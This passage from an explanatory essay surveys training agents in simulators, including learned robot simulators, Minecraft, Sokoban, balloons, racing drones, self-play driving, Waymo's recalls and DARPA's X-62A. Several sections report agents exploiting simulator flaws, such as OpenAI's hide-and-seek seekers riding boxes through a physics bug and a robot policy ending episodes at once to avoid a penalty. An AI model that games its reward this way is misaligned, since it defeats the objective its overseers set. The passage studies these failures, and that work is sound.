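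In a strategic task, the difficulty of a world also depends on the other agents in it. An opponent that is harmless on an open map may be dangerous on a crowded one. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, which therefore chooses the world and the opponent together. It also describes MADRID, which searches for situations in which a trained policy fails and keeps a varied collection of them. MADRID is faster than the attack on KataGo because it does not train an adversary, and the variety helps anyone who wants to repair several weaknesses at once.

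### Who chooses the range of variation

All of these methods can vary only what a designer has made variable. Automatic generation selects well among the worlds that those choices allow. For CoinRun, somebody had to think of moving the coin. A generator of driving worlds with controls for grip, fog and traffic can combine them in ways its designer never imagined, but it can't produce a cyclist if the simulator has none.

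The designer also decides which settings vary together. Suppose a retailer's simulator draws customer demand, credit and a rival's prices independently. Each will be in its worst tenth in one episode out of ten, but all three will be there together in only one out of a thousand. In a real recession, all three may worsen at once. An agent trained in this simulator has practised for weak demand, tight credit and a price war, but has hardly ever met the combination that could bankrupt the company. Checking the range of each setting separately would not reveal this problem.

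The rules of Go fix every legal move, so an adversary can search for weaknesses that no one suspected, without a person guessing what to vary. Such searches found the early passes, the rings and the gifts. There is no complete list of possible moves for a market or a war. A search there can still find bad combinations of known factors, which is worth doing, but the designers have to get new factors from other sources, such as past failures, people who work in the field or small-scale trials.

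### From games to other tasks in language models

Large language models have already learned from a large amount of text before they train on a game, so a habit they acquire by playing, such as checking what an opponent could do next, might also help with problems unrelated to the game. *SPIRAL* (2025) pursues this idea with self-play on zero-sum games from TextArena, a collection of text-based games. According to its full title, such self-play "incentivizes reasoning".

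A model that scores better on a mathematics test after game training may have learned only to finish its answers in the expected format or to write longer solutions, which many kinds of training could teach. The better score alone would therefore not be enough to show that skills learned in the game carried over to mathematics. One useful control would train the same starting model for equally long with rewards that do not depend on playing well. Another would train it to imitate records of good games, which would show whether trying moves and receiving outcomes adds anything to seeing the right moves.

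Chance could easily explain a small gain, such as a rise in a model's score from 40% to 44% on 500 problems. If the two tests use separate sets of problems, the standard error of that difference is about 3 points. Testing both versions on the same problems and repeating the training several times would make a real gain easier to detect.

A different strategic task, such as a negotiation with rules and opponents the model had not met in training, would be a more relevant test of strategic planning than mathematics. A gain in mathematics may reflect more careful calculation, which is useful to a planner, but it wouldn't show that the model can predict what a rival will do if that rival doesn't behave like a copy of itself.

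## Audits of learned simulators and of policies that exploit them

KataGo's weaknesses were all in the trained program, because its simulator followed the rules of Go exactly. When a simulator has errors, a policy can also learn to exploit them, even if engineers wrote the simulator by hand. OpenAI researchers found this when they trained agents to play hide-and-seek.

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues put hiders and seekers in a simulated play area with walls, ramps and boxes. The agents could move the ramps and boxes and lock them in place. The hiders earned a point at each step if no seeker could see any of them, and lost one otherwise. The seekers' rewards were the reverse.

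After about 25 million episodes, the hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and 10 million episodes later the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected this to be the last new strategy, but after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to climb a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground, so an agent on top of a box could grip it and move it too.

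The flaw was there from the start, but the seekers gained little from exploiting it until the hiders locked the ramps away. A check of the seekers' behaviour after 100 million episodes would probably have missed it. Packt Hub lists other tricks, such as hiders using the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area and seekers running at a wall with a ramp to launch themselves upwards. According to OpenAI, agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

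### How errors grow in a learned simulator

Baker and colleagues could trace the moving boxes to a rule about how agents push themselves. A learned simulator has no such rule to inspect, only the parameters of a neural network. To build one, engineers record a long series of situations, the actions taken in them and the situations that followed. They then train the network to predict each next situation, adjusting its parameters to reduce the errors.

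A policy can then practise inside the network as it would in any other simulator, with its actions and rewards based on the network's predictions. Each prediction in a rollout becomes part of the input for the next one, so errors can build up. Suppose that every step adds a new error e and multiplies the existing error by g. After n steps, the total error is

e × (1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹)

For 100 steps, this comes to 100e if g is 1, about 312e if g is 1.02, and about 43e if g is 0.98. The error in a long rollout therefore depends heavily on whether the simulator amplifies or damps its own earlier errors. One-step tests from recorded situations measure e but not g.

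### An audit of a walking robot's simulator

The Robotic World Model is a learned simulator of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot with 12 motorised joints. It represents the robot with 45 numbers, including its speed, tilt and joint angles, and predicts how they change in steps of 0.02 seconds. For each policy update, the model simulates 4,096 robots for 100 steps, or two seconds.

In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) rebuilt this simulator from its papers and released code, and checked that the outputs and training gradients matched the original exactly. Singh then trained new simulators on the only recording the original developers had released, 200 seconds of walking. To test policies outside the learned simulators, Singh built a separate physics model of the robot. The developers' policy fell in only 1 of 80 episodes in this model, so a competent policy can at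 least walk in it.

Singh worked alone, with AI assistance, and trained everything on a 2017 laptop. The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, all its data are simulated, and no policy ran on a real robot. Its results are therefore good evidence of how a learned simulator can fail, but not of how often such simulators fail.

In a pilot test, a policy trained in the released simulator fell in 10% of episodes in the physics model. Policies from three of Singh's rebuilt simulators fell in every episode, although they earned more reward in training (3.79 to 5.13, compared with 2.07). The rewards are not strictly comparable, because the released simulator subtracts a penalty for uncertainty and the three rebuilt ones did not, but choosing the policy with the highest simulated reward would still have meant choosing one that always fell.

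The main cause seems to be that the recording contained no falls, so the part of the simulator that predicts falls had no examples to learn from. At most 0.2% of 512 imagined episodes in the rebuilt simulators ended in a fall, while the same policies fell in all 80 physics episodes. Even when Singh supplied the robot's true movements leading up to a fall, these simulators predicted a fall within the next 0.2 seconds in at most 12% of cases. Training in such a simulator therefore does little to teach a policy balance.

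The policies also went far outside the recorded situations. In training, each imagined robot had to follow a command that set its walking speed and turning rate, and only 12.8% of these commands were near one of the 21 in the recording. The failed policies' imagined movements were 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those of the developers' policy.

A retailer could make the same mistake by training a simulator only on records from shops that are still open. The simulator would have no examples of bankruptcy, so a policy trained in it could learn to take on any amount of debt.

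### Training a simulator on its own predictions

Engineers often train a simulator by teacher forcing, which means giving it the true previous situation at every step. The simulator's own errors therefore never appear in its inputs during training. Robotic World Model instead trains its simulator to predict eight steps in a row from its own predictions, so that training also penalises errors that grow over those steps.

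Singh compared the two methods on recorded episodes that the simulators had not trained on. Teacher forcing had an error about 10% lower than the other method's one step ahead, but 1.5 times as large after 24 steps, twice as large after 100 and five times as large after 368. At the growth rates Singh measured, a small error would grow to about 3.4 times its original size over two seconds in a simulator trained to predict single steps, but shrink to about 42% of its original size in one trained on eight of its own steps.

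This remedy slowed the growth of errors but did not make the simulator good enough. After two seconds, in which the robot had walked 1.5 metres, the better simulators misplaced it by an average of 0.51 metres. Assuming that the robot kept its last measured velocity gave a smaller error of 0.45 metres. None of the simulators that Singh trained from scratch in this way produced a policy that walked.

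### Keeping rollouts short

Another remedy is to start each rollout from a recorded situation and stop after a few steps. In the formula above, with g at 1.02, ten steps give a total error of about 11e instead of 312e. However, short rollouts don't show how a plan ends, so a value estimate has to stand in for everything after the last step. The benefits of strategic plans often come late, and then most of a plan's computed value comes from that estimate.

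Singh did not test policies trained on short rollouts, but some of the audit's measurements bear on them. From step 29 onwards, the simulators trained with teacher forcing predicted worse than an assumption of no change, so stopping after 10 or 20 steps would have avoided their worst predictions. Stopping early would not have supplied the missing falls, though, because the rebuilt simulators overlooked most falls even within 0.2 seconds, which is ten steps.

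### Penalising disagreement

Networks trained on the same data tend to make similar predictions in familiar situations and different predictions in unfamiliar ones. Engineers can subtract a measure of this disagreement from the policy's reward, which discourages the policy from going where the simulator is unreliable. RWM-U, the follow-up to the Robotic World Model, does this with five sets of predictions. According to Singh, its developers used it to train policies from recorded data alone and transferred them to a real robot, so the method can work.

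In Singh's tests, the disagreement ranked errors well but was much too small. At 100 steps, its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, compared with the roughly 68% expected if the disagreement measured the error correctly. Reaching 68% would have required multiplying the disagreement by 6.6 at one step and by 31 at 100 steps, so no single penalty weight would be right throughout a rollout. The earlier guarantee for pessimistic planning needs a penalty at least as large as the simulator's overestimate, which ranking errors well doesn't ensure.

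The estimate is overconfident partly because each of the five predictors shares 89% of its parameters with the others, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Using five separately trained networks made the estimate about twice as accurate, but it was still far too confident.

A penalty can also be too strong. In one of Singh's later simulators, the predictors disagreed so much that the penalty outweighed any reward for walking. Suppose walking earns 1 per step and the penalty is 1.5. A walk of 100 steps then scores −50, while falling over after one step scores −0.5. Singh's policy learned to end its imagined episodes immediately, cutting their average length from 228 steps to one.

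### Adding data from new behaviour

If a policy reaches situations that the recorded data doesn't cover, engineers can run it outside the simulator, record what happens, retrain the simulator and repeat. Dann and colleagues collected data where their simulator was wrong and got good results with it in simple control tasks. Singh tried two related approaches but did not repeat the cycle with each new policy.

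In the first, Singh trained simulators from scratch on 6 million steps from the physics model. Just over half came from the developers' policy, a quarter from policies trained earlier in the audit (many of which fell often), and the rest from noisy or random movement. The longest-trained simulator predicted new physics data more accurately than the released one at 1, 8 and 100 steps. But the developers' policy fell in 39% of imagined episodes in the longest-trained simulator, compared with none in the released one. Policies trained in a version that had half as much training did not walk either.

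This is weak evidence against adding data, because Singh found two mistakes in the experiment. The simulators scaled the robot's measurements differently from the original, so body tilt, for example, got too little weight. They were also trained on at most a fifth of the 6 million steps.

Singh's second approach avoided both mistakes by making small changes to the released simulator. Singh fine-tuned copies of it on data from the physics model for between 5 and 320 updates, then trained two or three policies in each of 18 copies. Singh scored each policy on walking, a measure on which the developers' policy gets 0.942 and standing still gets 0.069. A copy counted as a failure if most of the policies trained in it scored below 0.15.

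All 18 copies predicted the physics model more accurately than the released simulator did at one and eight steps, yet 13 of them failed. At the original learning rate, 20 updates were enough to cause failure. The three copies with the lowest error at one step all failed, as did the three with the lowest error at eight steps. Only two copies improved at 100 steps, and the data did not establish whether error at 100 steps predicts walking.

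Running the developers' policy inside each simulator was a better check. Ranking the simulators by how well it performed there, or by how much disagreement it caused among the predictors, matched the ranking by their policies' walking scores with a correlation of about 0.8. However, all of these simulators descend from the released one, and Singh warns that the check may only measure how far each has moved from it. The check also needs a policy already known to work, which a company entering a new market doesn't have.

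Singh does not know why the more accurate copies gave worse policies. Fine-tuning may have made the predictors disagree more, so that the penalty discouraged walking too strongly, but this is untested. Accuracy on recorded movements poorly predicted what a policy would learn.

### Dreamer 4 in Minecraft

Agents trained inside a learned simulator can also perform well. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained an agent, Dreamer 4, to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft without playing the game during training. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, which the agent chooses based on the images on the screen. They report that Dreamer 4 is the first agent to obtain diamonds by learning only from recorded play, and that it substantially outperforms an earlier OpenAI agent trained on 100 times as much data.

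The simulator first learns from videos to predict what the player will see next. Only a small part of the videos needs to include the player's actions. The agent then learns to imitate the recorded actions and to predict rewards for several tasks. Finally, it improves its policy by reinforcement learning inside the simulator, starting each rollout from a recorded situation.

Hafner and colleagues limit how much errors grow by training the simulator on noisy versions of past frames, so it learns to predict from imperfect inputs. During rollouts, they add a little noise to the frames already generated, which makes the simulator less sensitive to small flaws in those frames. They also train the network to predict each clean frame directly, because the usual prediction target caused subtle errors that accumulated in long videos.

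The reinforcement learning also penalises the agent for departing from the imitation policy. The penalty is 0.3 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Suppose the agent has two possible actions and takes one of them 90% of the time. The penalty is about 0.17 if the imitation policy takes that action 40% of the time, and about 1.15 if it does so only 1% of the time. The agent can therefore improve on common behaviour with a fairly small penalty, but it needs a large gain in reward to justify doing something the recorded players almost never did.

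This probably prevents much simulator exploitation, but it would also make it harder to discover strategies that human experts avoid, such as Ataraxos's unusual flag positions in Stratego.

Dreamer 4 also depends on the recordings to guide it through the long task. Its discount factor is 0.997, so a reward 1,000 steps away counts for about 5% of its value, and one 20,000 steps away counts for practically nothing. The agent could not have learned its first moves from the diamond reward alone, and presumably learned them mostly from imitation and the rewards for other tasks. The result is still strong evidence that a policy trained in a neural-network simulator can succeed in the game itself, at least when the recordings are varied and the game's rules stay the same.

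### Plans that succeed only in imagination

A learned simulator can also help an agent choose a plan just before acting. *Train an Imaginative Agent* (2026) presented Agima, a neural network that proposes actions, generates images of their results and uses the images to judge whether a plan will work. One of its tests was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

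Agima first learned from example solutions to puzzles with two boxes. It then solved 40% of puzzles with four boxes when it saw the real board after every five moves. A version trained to plan without generating images solved only 2%. The researchers also replaced the generated images with true images of what the proposed actions would do, which shows how much the prediction errors cost:

| Task | Success with generated images | Success with true images |
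|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 40% | 43% |
| Pacman | 37% | 81% |
| Finding a way through a maze | 40% | 69% |
| Pushing a T-shaped object into place | 18% | 47% |

Agima's simulator was nearly good enough for Sokoban at this range. In Pacman, where a ghost chases the player, prediction errors accounted for more than half of the lost success. Agima's success rate in Pacman fell from 84% when it was given the real game state after every move to 6% when it was given only the starting position.

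The researchers then trained Agima further with reinforcement learning on Sokoban. The reward depended on executing each plan in the actual puzzle, so Agima received no reward for a plan that succeeded only in the images it generated. It still misjudged some plans. Partway through this training, it wrote of one plan that "all boxes reach their targets in 9 moves", but the plan failed when executed.

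Figures from the end of training suggest that this was common. By then, Agima imagined one plan and considered another only if it predicted that the first would fail. These rejections were reliable, since 95.5% to 100% of the rejected plans, depending on the type of puzzle, failed when the researchers executed them. But Agima considered a second plan in only about 31% of the 400 test puzzles. In the other 69%, it went ahead with its first plan, presumably because it predicted success. It solved only 41% of all the puzzles, so at least 28% must have ended with the failure of a first plan that it had not rejected. That is about four in ten of the first plans it accepted, and the true share is higher if any later plans succeeded.

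Agima's search method helps explain why its approvals were less reliable than its rejections. Agima carries out the first plan that looks good, even if the plan looks good only because of an error. When an error makes a good plan look bad, Agima simulates another plan and may still solve the puzzle.

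## Field trials of policies trained in simulation

Apart from matches against people, nearly all the tests so far took place inside computers. Even Singh's walking policies only had to stay upright in a second physics program. A field trial puts the policy in control of a real machine, which exposes it to whatever the simulator left out. Such trials are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, so engineers run few of them and often correct the simulator with real measurements first.

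### Balloons in uncertain winds

Loon, a sister company of Google, used balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access, and wanted them to stay within 50 kilometres of a chosen point. A balloon could steer only by rising or sinking until it found a wind that blew the right way. *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning* (Bellemare, Candido and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller that learned in a simulator to keep a balloon within that range.

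The task requires planning with poor information. A balloon measures the wind only at its current and recent positions, and forecasts for other altitudes can be wrong. It also runs on solar power, so it doesn't always have enough energy for the best manoeuvre. *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Candido, 2020) puts the number of possible decision sequences at about 3⁹⁶⁰, which has 459 digits.

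Loon already had its own simulator of balloons in the stratosphere. The researchers took winds from historical weather records and added random noise to their speed and direction, according to Axios' *A new AI can pilot balloons in the stratosphere* (2020). The same day's weather could therefore produce many flights, which discouraged the agent from relying completely on any one forecast. The agent trained for tens of millions of simulated hours, or thousands of years. Engineers then added a layer of safety software around the trained network.

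In July 2019, Loon flew one balloon with the learned controller above Peru and another nearby with the controller its engineers had refined over many years. Candido, who had worked on the older controller, reports that the learned one kept its balloon closer to the target throughout the test. This was a good design because both balloons met much the same weather, but with only one pair, the difference could have been luck.

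A larger test over the Pacific lasted 39 days and totalled nearly 3,000 flight hours, an average of about three balloons in the air at a time. The learned controller kept its balloons within 50 kilometres of the target more often than the older system and used less power. The older controller tended to send balloons quickly towards the target, overshoot and turn back, whereas the learned one let them drift inside the permitted area and used power mainly when they had left it.

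Loon chose a site where the older controller was known to perform extremely well, so the learned controller had a strong competitor. But the older controller's success there also suggests that the winds were fairly easy to work with. Candido describes no failures, so it is unclear what kind of weather would have made the new controller fail. Loon moved the new controller into normal operation soon afterwards and used it until the company closed in 2021.

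### A racing drone and 50 seconds of real flight

Swift, a drone from the University of Zurich and Intel, had much smaller margins for error. Racing drones can exceed 100 kilometres an hour. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues raced Swift against three human champions on a 75-metre lap with seven gates (*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, 2023).

The team built the simulator from the equations of flight and fitted its model of air resistance and lift to real flights on the track. The simulator also modelled the battery and the flight controller, and could predict the commands to each motor to within 1%. The policy received 31 numbers, such as the drone's position and speed and the location of the next gate, and chose the thrust and rates of rotation. It was rewarded at every step, mainly for getting closer to the next gate and keeping that gate in the camera's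 view. A crash brought a penalty and ended the episode. The first round of training took 50 minutes on one workstation.

Kaufmann and colleagues then flew the real drone through the track three times, for about 50 seconds in total. An external camera system recorded the drone's true position, while the drone estimated its position from its own sensors. The team compared the estimated positions with the true ones, and the simulated accelerations with the real ones, to measure how the simulator differed from reality.

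The sensing errors were partly random, because fast flight blurs the camera image and the position estimate drifts. The team therefore fitted a statistical model to generate similar errors. The flight errors were mostly repeatable, so the simulator adjusted the drone's acceleration using the five most similar recorded moments. The policy then trained in the corrected simulator for a fifth as many steps as in the first round. A second round of real flights and corrections changed its lap time by only about 0.02 seconds.

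Unlike many earlier teams, this one did not randomise the drone's physical properties. To compare the two approaches, it tested several controllers in simulations with realistic sensing errors, realistic aerodynamics or both. A policy trained with randomised sensing and physics couldn't complete a single lap under any of these conditions, while Swift completed every lap. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours Swift, which had practised with errors measured on the real drone. When they gave the other controllers the same data on sensing errors, those controllers improved but still didn't finish reliably.

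Each pilot had a week to practise on the track before the races:

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |

Swift won 15 of 25 races. Coin tosses would produce a record at least this good about 21% of the time, so the wins alone show that Swift could compete with the champions but not that it was better. Stronger evidence that it was better is its fastest race, which beat the best human time by half a second. Swift had some advantages, including faster reactions and a sensor that measures acceleration, but its camera delivered only a quarter as many images per second as the pilots' cameras.

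Swift lost ten races, four by hitting the opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower. The policy had no information about its opponent, so it flew every race as a time trial. It could take too much risk when ahead and too little when behind, whereas a human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash.

Swift's training also didn't include recovering from a crash, whereas human pilots can hit something at full speed and keep racing if the drone still flies. A change in lighting could make Swift's vision system fail. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest training the vision system and the model of sensing errors in more varied conditions.

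### Learning to drive among copies of itself

A driving policy must account for other road users, who respond to its actions and have destinations it can't observe. By contrast, wind does not react to a balloon, and Swift's training left out its opponent. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) generated other road users' reactions through self-play in GIGAFLOW, a simulator they built at Apple.

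Every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian in GIGAFLOW uses the same neural network with different settings. The simulator randomly picks each agent's size and how much weight its reward gives to goals such as reaching a destination, avoiding collisions and obeying traffic lights. An agent with a low weight on traffic lights learns to run red lights, and a few agents drive against the traffic. No agent can see another's settings or destination, so each has to learn to deal with unpredictable drivers.

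The agents practised on eight artificial maps with 136 kilometres of road in total, which the simulator randomly stretched, skewed and flipped. It also added noise to the agents' movements and observations. The simulator was not corrected using recordings of human driving. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, equivalent to 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. At the reported cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, a full run costs less than $8,000.

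Some skills appeared only after a lot of training. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. Cars in the farthest lane still merged only some of the time after 10 billion training steps, but every car got through reliably after 100 billion. A filter similar to the one in Ataraxos discarded up to 80% of the steps to concentrate training on such situations.

All the tests of GIGAFLOW's policy were also simulated. The policy beat the previous best on all three established benchmarks used, CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax, although some of those competitors had been designed for just one benchmark. CARLA has artificial routes of one to three kilometres. The other two start from recordings of real traffic, but each scenario lasts only 8 to 14 seconds, and a simple driving program controls the other vehicles. In Waymax those vehicles follow the paths of recorded human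 drivers, but the people in the recordings can't respond to the policy.

The policy collided in 187 of Waymax's 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues reviewed every case and judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault. Seventy-eight of the scenarios began with a collision already under way, and in the other 104 the program that drove the other vehicles caused an unavoidable crash, for example by swerving into the policy's car. The researchers blamed none of the 15 collisions in nuPlan on the policy.

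The researchers made these judgements themselves, but many are hard to dispute. For example, no driver can avoid a collision when the test starts with a pedestrian and the car overlapping. If the judgements are right, the benchmarks can no longer measure much improvement, because the test simulators cause nearly all the remaining failures. A policy could reduce its collisions further only by learning how a faulty driving program behaves, which would not help on a real road.

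In simulation, GIGAFLOW's policy drove over 3 million kilometres between incidents. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues compare this with the roughly 829,000 kilometres that American drivers cover per police-reported crash. But in the simulated test, the same policy controlled all the road users, with settings that put safety first and less noise than in training. A car on a real road would meet people who drive differently, and it would have to detect them with cameras and other sensors, whereas GIGAFLOW gives the policy their positions and speeds directly. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues state that their work took place entirely in simulation and that claims about real roads must wait for methods of transferring the policy.

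### Later work on self-play driving

Researchers have since tried to bring self-play closer to real roads. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce GIGAFLOW's results using other software, with the long-term aim of driving in the Estonian city of Tartu. Its models did not reach GIGAFLOW's performance. *TerraZero* (2026) criticises GIGAFLOW for its artificial maps and for giving all its agents the same kind of dynamics.

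Training on more varied roads seems to help a great deal. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) tested policies among vehicles controlled by a simple program. A policy trained on 10 maps caused a collision in 42.8% of tests. The collision rate fell to 5.8% with 1,000 maps and 3.2% with 10,000, but showed no clear further improvement with 50,000. This resembles the Procgen results, in which agents trained on few levels did badly on new ones.

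Self-play can also settle on habits that work among copies but confuse people. Two copies may learn that the car on the left goes first at a narrow gap, which would endanger a human driver who follows another custom. *SPACeR* (2025) identifies such differences from human behaviour as one of the main challenges in using self-play policies on real roads. A small amount of human driving data may reduce the problem. In the experiments with different numbers of maps, 30 minutes of human examples cut at-fault collisions from 28.9% to 16.8% for policies trained on 100 maps, while three hours of examples cut them only to 21.8%.

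Other researchers want the policy to drive from camera images. This slows training because the simulator has to render what each car would see. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a simulator called Gigapixel that renders less realistic images so that it runs fast enough for self-play. These later results also come from simulation. The strongest evidence from real roads comes from a company that combines simulation with a very large amount of real driving.

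### How Waymo uses simulation

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven nearly 200 million miles autonomously and that its driving software had covered billions of miles in simulation. It also introduced the Waymo World Model, a learned simulator based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's network for generating interactive scenes.

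A simulator trained only on recordings from Waymo's cars would have few examples of events those cars have rarely encountered. Genie 3 learned from a huge and varied set of videos, so it can generate scenes such as a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac or an elephant in the road. Waymo trained Genie 3 further to produce camera images and readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The company's driving software can therefore receive the same kinds of input it gets in a real car.

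Engineers can change the car's actions in a recorded drive, for example to find out whether it could safely have gone ahead where it gave way. They can also move other road users in a scene, alter the road layout and traffic lights, or set the weather and time of day with a written description. The system can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into a scene with simulated lidar.

Ordinary domain randomisation would need specific settings for a flood, but engineers can now request one without programming how the water moves. Someone still has to think to request it, and the generated scene may contain important errors. For example, a flooded street can look convincing but misrepresent the water's depth. Waymo published examples of such scenes but no measurements of their accuracy, and it acknowledges that quality is harder to maintain in longer simulations. A more efficient version of the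 model can run longer scenes, such as passing a stopped vehicle on a freeway.

Waymo describes these simulations as a way to prepare its software for rare events and to test it. The company doesn't explain in its announcement how much of the driving policy comes from reinforcement learning rather than imitation of human drivers or hand-written rules. Its results on the road are therefore evidence about the whole system, and can't show what simulated practice achieves by itself.

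### Waymo's safety record

In September 2026, Waymo published an analysis of more than 270 million miles of autonomous driving in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, up to the end of June. It estimated that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. That works out to about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. It also estimated 95% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries, 93% fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians, and 86% fewer involving cyclists.

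Waymo did the analysis itself, but the number of crashes is large enough that chance probably doesn't explain the difference. Quartz reported on an earlier analysis of over 220 million miles, which had similar results. It noted that the research had been peer reviewed and that federal authorities receive the fleet's crash data. It also reported analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

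On its safety website, Waymo compares its crash rates with human rates on surface streets, which exclude freeways. A low crash rate on those streets is weak evidence about how the cars handle a closed freeway lane. The injury figures also leave out traffic violations in which nobody is hurt, even repeated ones.

### School buses, closed lanes and police signals

American drivers must stop for a school bus that shows flashing red lights. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in October 2025 after reports that Waymo's cars were not stopping. Austin's school district documented 19 violations. In one of them, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a pupil was crossing. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

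Waymo finished installing a software fix for its cars' behaviour around school buses in November 2025 and issued a recall the following month. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the school bus incidents had happened after the fix, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. NHTSA must determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later violations. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

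In another series of incidents, several Waymo cars drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into the construction zone beyond, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. As a result, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 vehicles in June 2026 (Dent, 2026, *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*). In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways because of repeated incidents of this kind, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide.

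Waymo then filed two more recalls, which covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was because vehicles had entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving in them. Waymo was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall, and said these events had caused no collisions or injuries.

The other recall concerned police officers and emergency workers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The right action then depends on a signal the car can no longer see. Waymo had already installed the software update for this problem.

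None of these reports attributes the incidents to a gap in Waymo's simulator. A car might enter a closed lane because its sensors missed a sign, it relied too heavily on a map that showed the lane as open, or its policy had learned the wrong response. Poor coverage in simulation could contribute to any of these, but so could faults unrelated to simulation. School buses are also common in American traffic, so someone at Waymo had probably thought of them.

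The incidents do show why a good average is not enough to judge how a policy handles a particular situation. If cars meet a certain kind of road closure once in a million miles and always handle it wrongly, they will make about 270 mistakes in 270 million miles, possibly without injuring anyone. Counting crashes would then miss the problem, while video of the closures, police reports and complaints from schools can reveal it much sooner.

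### From simulated dogfights to a real aircraft

In air combat, a policy must also deal with an opponent who is trying to win. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began with programs that controlled simulated F-16 fighters in dogfights, or close-range battles. In December 2022, its researchers loaded their software into the X-62A, an F-16 modified for flight tests, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Moving from simulated to real aircraft took less than three years.

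In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and then flew the aircraft nose to nose, within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour (DefenseScoop, 2024). Two pilots stayed in the X-62A's cockpit for safety. Public accounts describe the manoeuvres but give no score, so they show that the software could fly such an engagement but not whether it could beat a good pilot.

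While moving from simulation to a real aircraft, the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight for the next morning's flight. The published accounts don't separate corrections to the learned policies from changes to safety systems and other software, so the line count can't be used to measure the simulator's errors.

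An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said it was critical to fly the agents to check how live flight differs from the simulator. The X-62A has a safety system that lets the team fly an updated agent within hours, without a new airworthiness problem each time. Flights continued in 2024, according to DARPA's *ACE*, and US Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the aircraft that May.

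### Why these policies survived the move

Loon and Swift both benefited from well-understood physics. The equations of flight already described most of the drone's motion, so Swift needed only 50 seconds of new recordings to model the remaining error. Singh's simulators, by contrast, had to learn all of a robot's motion from recordings. No comparable equations describe how a driver will behave at a narrow gap, which is one reason driving needs so much more evidence.

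Repetition also made the corrections more useful. Swift's real flights passed through the same gates as its races, so the data covered nearly every situation it would meet unless it crashed. The X-62A team could fly a manoeuvre, correct the software and repeat the manoeuvre the next day. Loon's flights lasted much longer, but the balloon faced nearly the same decision every few minutes, and it usually had time to drift back after a poor choice.

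A repeatable task is easier to verify, too. If failures are independent and a policy completes n attempts without one, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. The average American driver has one police-reported crash per 829,000 kilometres. To show that its car crashes no more often than that, a company would need about 2.5 million kilometres without a crash, which a thousand cars each driving 300 kilometres a day could cover in just over a week. But this calculation assumes that later driving resembles the test, so a test without closed freeway lanes provides no direct evidence of how the car handles them.

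## Simulated people, workers and businesses compared with real ones

Most strategic plans depend on how customers, suppliers and workers respond. Engineers can write equations for how a drone moves, and a driver at a narrow gap has only a few options, but a customer who wants a refund, a supplier who is late or a worker who has misread an instruction can write anything. Nobody has equations for these responses, so developers increasingly use a large language model as the simulator.

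The developer gives the language model a description of the setting, its rules and the history so far. The agent then acts, for example by emailing a supplier or calling a software tool, and the language model writes the reply that the supplier or tool might have sent. The reply is added to the history, and the agent acts again. At the end, a language model can also judge whether the agent succeeded, and its verdict becomes the reward.

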